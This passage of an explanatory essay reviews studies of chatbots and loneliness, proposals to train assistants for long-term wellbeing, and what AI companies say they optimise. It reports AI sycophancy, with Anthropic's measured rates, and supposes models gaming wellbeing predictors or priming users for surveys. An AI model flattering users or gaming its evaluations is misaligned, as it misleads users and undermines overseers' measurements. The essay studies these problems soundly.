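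The most instructive of these studies got different results from two measures of loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* calls it an exploratory study with four surveys. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

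Either measure could be better. A single question may detect a real change in feeling that a stable scale responds too slowly to show. It may also reflect a passing mood, or what people happen to mean by isolation that month. A developer who chose one of these measures as the criterion for an assistant would in effect be choosing which result to accept.

### Two weeks without an assistant

A deactivation experiment avoids self-selection into AI use by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages.

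These were ordinary users rather than people seeking companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after they ended | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
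| Interactions in person | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14, not significant |
| Time spent working | −0.05, not significant |

Participants' emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, some described taking questions to other people, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such requests for help also keep people in touch, so an assistant that answers them well gives people one less reason to make contact. Each of those answers would be scored as a success under a completion measure.

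The trial did not compare ratings of the assistant with later loneliness, so it does not directly test satisfaction ratings, but it is relevant to engagement. Every participant was a daily user, so a measure based on engagement would count ChatGPT as serving them all, yet on average they were slightly less lonely without it. The time participants spent on ChatGPT each day did not predict how much stopping would reduce their loneliness, but those who had held an account longer tended to have larger reductions.

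Several features of the trial make the size of the effect uncertain. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. They could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining for two weeks, but only $5.71 for abstaining for one day. This difference probably helps explain why 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group completed the main study's final survey. By the later follow-up, the figures were 76% and 66%. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers had also chosen a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. In such a trial, estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too large.

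The persistence of the effect is hard to explain. Two weeks after the trial, people who had abstained reported using AI much less than the others, but among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was small and not significant. There may be too few records to show a real difference. Alternatively, people who had just spent two weeks without AI may have given answers that fit that experience. The same bias could affect the loneliness result, which is also self-reported.

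Lower loneliness also does not mean that these people were better off overall, because the trial did not measure the value of the help they went without. It also included only people willing to abstain for $40 a week, so the results leave out anyone who valued their assistant more than that.

### Studies in which chatbots helped

Other experiments suggest the opposite. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. In their week-long longitudinal study, the companion kept reducing loneliness. They attribute much of the effect to people feeling heard, which is close to what users in Ibrahim's trial valued in the sycophantic assistant.

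The best evidence of lasting benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) followed 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks while the others were on a waiting list. Symptoms fell roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations more in the Therabot group, and the advantage remained at eight weeks. These effects are several times larger than any in the trials of general assistants.

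Therabot's users also rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists. High ratings and improved welfare can therefore occur together. The trial does not show whether such ratings could be used to identify the better of two chatbots, because the people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate.

### Why the results disagree

Trial length explains some of the conflict. In Kirk's trial, friendly conversations lifted mood less as the weeks went by, so a one-week study would have found a larger benefit. But longer use does not by itself turn benefit into harm. Therabot's benefits lasted eight weeks, and abstaining from AI reduced loneliness within two.

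The comparison group explains more. Each trial asks whether a chatbot is better than something else, and the alternatives differ greatly:

| Alternative to the chatbot | Study | How people with the chatbot fared |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for treatment | Therabot | Much fewer symptoms |
| Watching videos | De Freitas and colleagues | Less lonely |
| Talking about hobbies with the same AI | Luettgau and colleagues | No lasting difference |
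| A colder version of the same AI | Kirk and colleagues | No difference in health |
| A neutral version of the same AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | Less satisfied with their social lives |
| Two weeks of ordinary life without AI | Zhao and colleagues | Slightly lonelier |

Suppose an hour with a chatbot lowers loneliness by 1 point compared with an hour alone, and an hour with a friend lowers it by 3. Someone who uses the chatbot only when nobody else is around becomes less lonely. But if more than a third of the chatbot hours replace hours with friends, the person ends up lonelier, even though every chatbot conversation helped at the time. The user would rate each conversation highly in both cases. De Freitas and Zhao could therefore both be right, since De Freitas measured the effect of a conversation, while Zhao also included the effect of losing whatever the conversations replaced.

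How a chatbot compares with a person seems to depend on how long users are followed. Metko summarises an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a chatbot lifted mood immediately, but contact with real people did more to reduce loneliness over the long term. De Freitas had found the two about equal over a shorter period.

Differences between study populations probably matter, though the evidence is mixed. Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, while many people in a representative sample are already fairly well and have little room to improve. The survey of Character.AI users suggests that people with few friends are most at risk, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects on their main outcomes among people with weaker social ties.

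Therabot was designed to treat symptoms, while Kirk's friendliest models were designed only to form a bond with users. Therabot's trial cannot show whether this design explains its success, because it compared Therabot with a waiting list, and any attentive chatbot might have helped people in distress more than waiting did. To find out, researchers would have to give similar patients either Therabot, a general assistant or a place on the waiting list, and ask the first two groups to rate every conversation. Comparing each group with the waiting list would show how much each chatbot helped, and the ratings would show whether patients rated the more helpful one higher.

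## Can long-term wellbeing be made a training target?

Trials like Therabot's can show whether a chatbot left people better off, but the results come months after its developers have finished training it. Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should make users' later wellbeing part of training. Neither paper reports training a model, and the proposals depend on whether anyone can measure wellbeing well enough, and often enough, to train on it.

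### Two proposals

Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for training that targets users' immediate preferences and neglects later effects on them. They divide wellbeing into four facets: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional wellbeing, and identity and agency, which includes self-worth and a sense of purpose. For each facet, they describe an early benefit that ratings capture and a gradual harm that ratings miss. For instance, someone who discusses their career with an assistant may learn something about themselves at first, but may trust their own judgement less after years of asking the assistant instead of reflecting.

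They also want developers to consider harms that no single user would report, such as a loss of shared knowledge if people stop contributing to it. They call for ways to turn diary studies and long-running surveys into training objectives, but don't recommend a particular wellbeing scale. They concede that such studies are hard to run with many users and rarely show which model behaviour caused a change.

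In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode for personal advice, trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Immediate preference would remain the objective for work such as coding and summarising. Their three principles are to change the objective, to let users choose the assistant's role, and to avoid paternalism. Users could choose a concierge that does as asked, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach might object to a user's plan to quit their job, but it would have to give a brief reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

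Anderson and colleagues would ask willing users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Developers would use the answers to evaluate models first, and to train them only once someone had validated the measures. They describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

| Signal | How a developer would get it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in each reply | Score whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, or supports them without endorsing their view | Evidence that the behaviour improves later outcomes |
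| Predicted outcome | Train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation | Past conversations with known outcomes |
| Actual outcome | Prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret | Follow-up of every user concerned |

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeating it over several weeks can stop the user from facing the situation, but no rating of a single reply would show this.

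### What the questionnaires would reward

Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. Psychologists and doctors have written several others that a developer might use. Each covers part of wellbeing, and a model could raise a user's score on any of them without improving the user's life.

| Instrument | What it asks about | How a model could improve the answers |
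|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements about one's life as a whole | Persuade users to expect less |
| PERMA Profiler | Mainly positive emotion, absorption, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Provide absorbing conversations and praise small achievements |
| WHO-5 | Cheerfulness, calm, energy, rest and interest in daily life over the past two weeks | Soothe a worry that the user ought to act on |
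| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often the person feels isolated or lacks companionship | Become the companion |
| Decision Regret Scale | Whether one particular decision was right, wise or harmful | Help users justify whatever they did |
| Goal attainment scaling | Progress towards goals set in advance | Steer users towards easy goals |

Small changes in a user's answers can raise their WHO-5 score even when the cause of their unhappiness remains. Each of the five answers scores from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by 4 to give a result out of 100. Suppose the user who is unhappy at work starts spending every evening with a soothing assistant. The answers about feeling calm and having interesting days each rise by one point, which adds 8 to the result. Feeling calmer is a real benefit, but the score doesn't reflect that the job is no better and the user has stopped looking for another.

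Regret seems closer to what matters in a decision about resigning, but how much regret people report can depend on when the developer asks. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s that people tend to have more regret about their actions in the short term, but more about their failures to act when they look back over many years. A survey after one month could therefore favour advice to stay, while one after ten years could favour advice to leave.

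Using several instruments makes this kind of gaming harder, especially if some do not rely on the user's feelings. A developer could ask whether users have work, how many months their savings would last and how often they see friends. These facts are also incomplete measures of wellbeing, since some people are poorer but happier after resigning. The assistant should not administer the survey or have access to its schedule, because a model trained to look for signs of how it is being graded could prepare users for the questions.

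### How many users a wellbeing measure needs

Large companies have enough users to detect small effects on wellbeing. Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to two versions of an assistant and surveys them three months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

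This gives about 1,570 people for a difference of 0.10, which is about the size of the loneliness effect in the trial where participants lost access to AI for two weeks. If the developer also surveys everyone beforehand, and the early and late scores correlate at 0.7, about 800 are enough. But the number rises steeply as the effect shrinks.

| What the developer wants to detect | Difference (standard deviations) | People per group |
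|---|---|---|
| Effect of a new version on all users | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| An effect half as large | 0.05 | 6,280 |
| An effect of 0.10 on 6% of users, averaged over everyone | 0.006 | 436,000 |
| One reply's share, if 200 replies contribute equally to an effect of 0.10 | 0.0005 | 63 million |

The 6% is realistic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people sought such guidance in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations with Claude. A developer could bring the number back to 1,570 by surveying only people who ask for personal advice. The developer would have to identify them before the experiment, because the new version might attract or discourage people who want advice.

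The last row shows why wellbeing makes a poor reward. The survey gives only one comparison between two versions after three months. The noise in that reward would be much larger than any one reply's contribution, although training algorithms can in principle learn from very noisy rewards.

Developers can test the long-term effects of an assistant's habit more easily than those of a single reply. They could randomly vary whether the assistant asks about savings before discussing a resignation and, independently, whether it suggests talking to a friend. They could then estimate the effect of each habit using the same users. If asking about savings improved later outcomes, developers could reward the assistant directly for asking. This experiment would provide the evidence that Anderson and colleagues' cheapest signal lacks.

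A measure of wellbeing is therefore more useful for deciding which version to release, though this use also has problems. If only a quarter of people answer the survey, the developer must invite four people for every response it needs, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and the unhappiest 5% of one group stop responding. That group's average rises by 0.11 standard deviations, as large as the effect the developer hoped to detect, although nobody is better off. The average also rises if the unhappiest users leave the product and the developer surveys only those who remain.

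Choosing the best of many versions also inflates that version's result. If ten versions are equally good and the developer surveys 1,570 users of each, the best will on average appear 0.04 standard deviations better than the rest by chance. Testing the chosen version again on new users would correct this. Finally, a developer may replace a model before a three-month survey ends. It could release the new version without waiting for the survey but keep a random group of users on the old one. If users of the new version then report lower wellbeing, the developer could reverse the change or avoid repeating it.

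### Predicting later wellbeing from early signs

Medical researchers who cannot wait years for a result often use a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for when this is safe. Let *T* be the version of the assistant that a user gets, *S* the early outcome and *Y* the user's wellbeing a year later. Besides predicting *Y*, the surrogate must satisfy

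$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The criterion requires that, among users with the same early outcome, the version of the assistant they used makes no further difference to how they fare. A thumbs-up would meet it only if people who liked a flattering reply about resigning fared as well as people who liked a candid one. The shopping assistants trained by Liang and colleagues received almost the same early ratings but differed greatly in how much they benefited buyers, so the early rating almost certainly did not meet the criterion.

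A surrogate that fails the criterion may mislead about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate do better, but the treatment does harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. Of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

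An assistant could do the same to a user's sense of clarity. Suppose that each standard deviation of clarity about a decision normally goes with wellbeing that is 0.5 higher a year later. A new version raises clarity by 0.4 standard deviations, so the developer expects wellbeing to rise by 0.20. But the new version raises clarity by discouraging second thoughts, which leads to worse decisions that lower wellbeing by 0.30. The net effect is a loss of 0.10.

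The paradox can arise even if a higher score on the surrogate never hurts anyone. For example, 70 of 100 users might gain a point of confidence that changes nothing in their lives, while the other 30 lose a point they needed. Average confidence rises by 0.4 points, but the only users whose lives change are worse off.

One answer is to use several early signs together. In a 2019 paper, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues called the resulting prediction a surrogate index. The developer first takes earlier users with known outcomes and estimates how their later wellbeing depended on a set of early signs *S*. It then applies that prediction to both groups in a new experiment:

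$$h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s], \qquad \text{estimated effect} = \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{new}] - \mathbb{E}[h(S) \mid \text{old}]$$

Suppose that among earlier users, later wellbeing rose by 0.2 for each unit of the rating and by 0.5 for each unit of still endorsing the decision a month later. A new version raises the rating by 0.3 and lowers endorsement by 0.2. The change in wellbeing predicted by the index is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the developer would reject a version it would have accepted on the rating alone.

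Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training programme in California. Employment data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. This is encouraging, but the early and late outcomes were both employment, and early signs may be less directly related to long-term wellbeing.

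The index relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. First, the early signs must together capture every way the version affects later wellbeing, as in Prentice's criterion. Second, the relationship between the signs and wellbeing must be the same for the earlier users as for the new ones. Training threatens the second assumption because it produces replies that the earlier users never saw. A developer would therefore need to follow some users of each new model for a year and re-estimate the index with their answers.

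The index might also help assign credit to individual replies, as in the second of Anderson and colleagues' signals. A model could predict the eventual outcome before and after each reply, and the reply's reward would be the change in the prediction. If a question about savings raises the predicted chance of a good outcome from 50% to 62%, and the next reply lowers it to 60%, the two replies receive rewards of +12 and −2 points. An empty reassurance that raises the prediction produces no net reward if the prediction falls back once the facts emerge.

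Anderson and colleagues note that rewards of this type, known as potential-based shaping, do not change which behaviour is best. This holds only if the true outcome remains part of the reward. If the prediction replaces the outcome, the assistant can learn to exploit the predictor's errors, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model.

### What Pinterest and Netflix mean by long-term value

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or films that people see, already train on predictions of a later outcome. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest looks for early signs that people will return. A useful sign must appear during or soon after a session, correlate with later visits, and still predict them after the analysis controls for the other signs.

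The study included people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time.

Clicking on many images seemed to predict more frequent visits mainly because people who saw more images also clicked more. When the researchers compared each person's click rate with that person's usual rate, more clicking went with fewer later visits. Saving images and exploring related ones still went with more visits. In an A/B test, rewards based on some of these deeper actions raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

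Wang and colleagues at first used a reward for Pinterest's home feed that penalised images people opened and closed within a second. Overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were coming back less. These users tended to decide faster, so closing an image in under a second did not always mean they were disappointed. Cutting the threshold to half a second solved the problem. A developer who tested an assistant briefly and looked only at the average could miss similar harm to a minority of users.

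Netflix describes its aim as "long-term member utility", which *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) defines as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. True long-term measures are noisy and slow, so Netflix uses separate reward models to estimate how strongly each act of viewing predicts that a member will return, explore more of the catalogue or keep watching. The recommender then learns more from viewing with higher estimates. Other rewards serve business aims, such as balancing films against games.

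In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new recommender raised the company's core metric by 0.006%, though the old and new recommenders also differed in other ways. Netflix doesn't define the metric. If it were the share of members who return, and that share were 90%, the gain would be about five more members returning out of every 100,000. A company with so many members can detect a change far too small to show that anyone's life improved.

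Both companies predict outcomes beyond the next click, but those outcomes are still forms of engagement. Pinterest's researchers link deeper actions only to longer sessions, faster return and retention. Treating these as signs of wellbeing would require assuming that people keep returning to what is good for them. Denton and colleagues point out that measures of this kind can miss addiction or weakening relationships, and can even make these problems worse.

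Retention is a more plausible measure of user welfare for films than for advice. Members can judge a film once they have watched it and cancel if too many disappoint them. Good advice about resigning may settle the matter and leave the user no reason to come back, while poor advice may bring them back every night. A developer that borrowed Netflix's method for an assistant would therefore have to replace retention with an outcome closer to the user's welfare, and would lose the abundant data the method depends on.

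### Who decides what is good for the user?

Even if the measure were accurate, one could object that a company has no business deciding how its users should live. Adults may want only help with a resignation letter and resent an assistant that treats every request as a chance to improve them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any objection and remain free to ignore it. They accept that this does not remove all paternalism, because the modes' names and the default also influence people.

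An opt-in mode may also miss the people who most need a challenge. In Ibrahim's test of three styles, slightly more than half of the people chose the flattering one. People who chose a coach would also differ from those who didn't, so comparing their wellbeing would not show whether the coach helped. The developer could instead randomly assign who gets the coach among people willing to try it.

A related objection is that users are the best judges of their own interests. They know how much they value security, free time or being near family, and they can't learn how to weigh these from a survey average. This is a good reason to defer to their goals, but a weaker one to defer to their thumbs-up ratings, which may rest on a mistaken belief about the job market or a wish for approval. A developer can defer to users' goals without relying on these ratings by asking users what they want before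 the conversation and, some time afterwards, whether they got it.

OpenAI similarly describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative, and wants models to follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. On that view, a model trained for wellbeing would need a limit on what it may do for the user's good. If a user asked for help with a resignation letter, the model could warn them against resigning, but could not deliberately write a weak letter to keep them in the job.

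Disagreement about what wellbeing means is harder to settle. Some philosophers equate it with pleasure, while Aristotle and his successors, whom Anderson and colleagues cite, emphasise developing one's abilities and living well. Suppose a user resigns to care for a dying parent. Their mood and income fall, but they find the year meaningful and don't regret the decision. It would score badly on the WHO-5 but well on the regret scale. Combining the two scores requires choosing weights, which is a value judgement.

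Experts disagree even when the aim seems clear. OpenAI asked 170 physicians and psychologists to review responses to people in mental health crises, and according to Platformer, the reviewers disagreed as much as 29% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Developers can still act where theories of wellbeing agree, since few people would approve of an assistant that confirms a delusion or helps someone cut off every friend. In other cases, the user's own goals are easier to defend as a criterion than a single company-wide score.

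A user's goals can also harm other people. For example, advice to resign without notice may suit the user but leave colleagues with the user's work. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others and check whether some groups receive more agreement or more challenge than others. A wellbeing survey of users could not replace these checks, because such effects would not appear in users' answers.

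Follow-up also raises privacy questions, because a company would have to ask about people's moods, jobs and relationships. Anderson and colleagues propose asking only volunteers and collecting as little as possible. They add that companies already shape people's habits through engagement measures that nobody outside the companies audits.

A developer can choose between two versions of an assistant using only each person's wellbeing score and the version they used, but to train on people's answers, it must link them to what those people said in private conversations. This greater intrusion on privacy gives developers a second reason, besides sample size, to use wellbeing for release decisions before using it as a reward.

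### What developers say they optimise

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defines success as users leaving the product having done what they came for. It says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, but it also counts return visits as a sign of success. OpenAI promised better measures of long-term usefulness without saying what they were.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), which announced tests of advertising, OpenAI said that it does not optimise for time spent. The company could keep that pledge while optimising for return visits. A model that brought people back for two minutes every day would be consistent with it, even if they returned only for reassurance. OpenAI has also reported record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of its growth. This doesn't mean it trains models on those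 numbers, but it has a reason to prefer models that raise them.

OpenAI measures some aspects of wellbeing. It says it uses evaluations, data from real conversations and user research to find risks such as delusion and self-harm, then trains the model to reduce unsafe responses. By February 2026 it had a Council on Well-Being and AI and a network of physicians to advise it, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). These efforts mostly concern preventing harm in a crisis and would not show whether ordinary advice about work left people better off.

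Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, by contrast, argues that an assistant is not necessarily more helpful when people spend more time with it or return more often, since the most useful conversation may be short. The company gives this as a reason not to carry advertising. However, it earns money from subscriptions, so it also benefits when people stay.

Anthropic reports tracking sycophancy, such as telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which users sought guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

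Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. During training, Claude produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude judged which better followed the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in tests on relationship advice, and less often on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the models, so it can't say how much the new data contributed.

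This is close to the first of Anderson and colleagues' signals, which scores each reply for behaviour that the developer hopes will improve users' lives. Experiments on flattery partly support that hope, but Anthropic has not shown that lowering the sycophancy score improves later wellbeing. It acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts what users did next, and proposes to interview people after they receive guidance.

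Meta has been more open about pursuing engagement, at least for its AI characters. Their developers published engagement as their aim and reported it for each version. Denton and colleagues at Google have made one of the strongest cases against relying on short-term satisfaction, but they write about the field as a whole and do not describe how Google trains or selects its own models.

Outsiders can check some of these statements by testing the products. OpenAI has said, for example, that ChatGPT should help someone think through a break-up instead of telling them what to do, and anyone can try such a question before and after an update. Researchers can also measure sycophancy without a company's help. But outsiders cannot see how much weight a company gave to each reward, which versions it rejected, or whether return rates were the deciding factor.

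Anderson and colleagues would require any company that markets a wellbeing mode to disclose what it optimises and how it evaluates the result, and to repeat the same tests after each major update. A company could make its claim easier to check by naming the wellbeing measure and follow-up period before a trial begins, then publishing the results for every version it tested, including how many people did not respond. Readers could then see whether the company released the version that users liked most or the one that left them better off.
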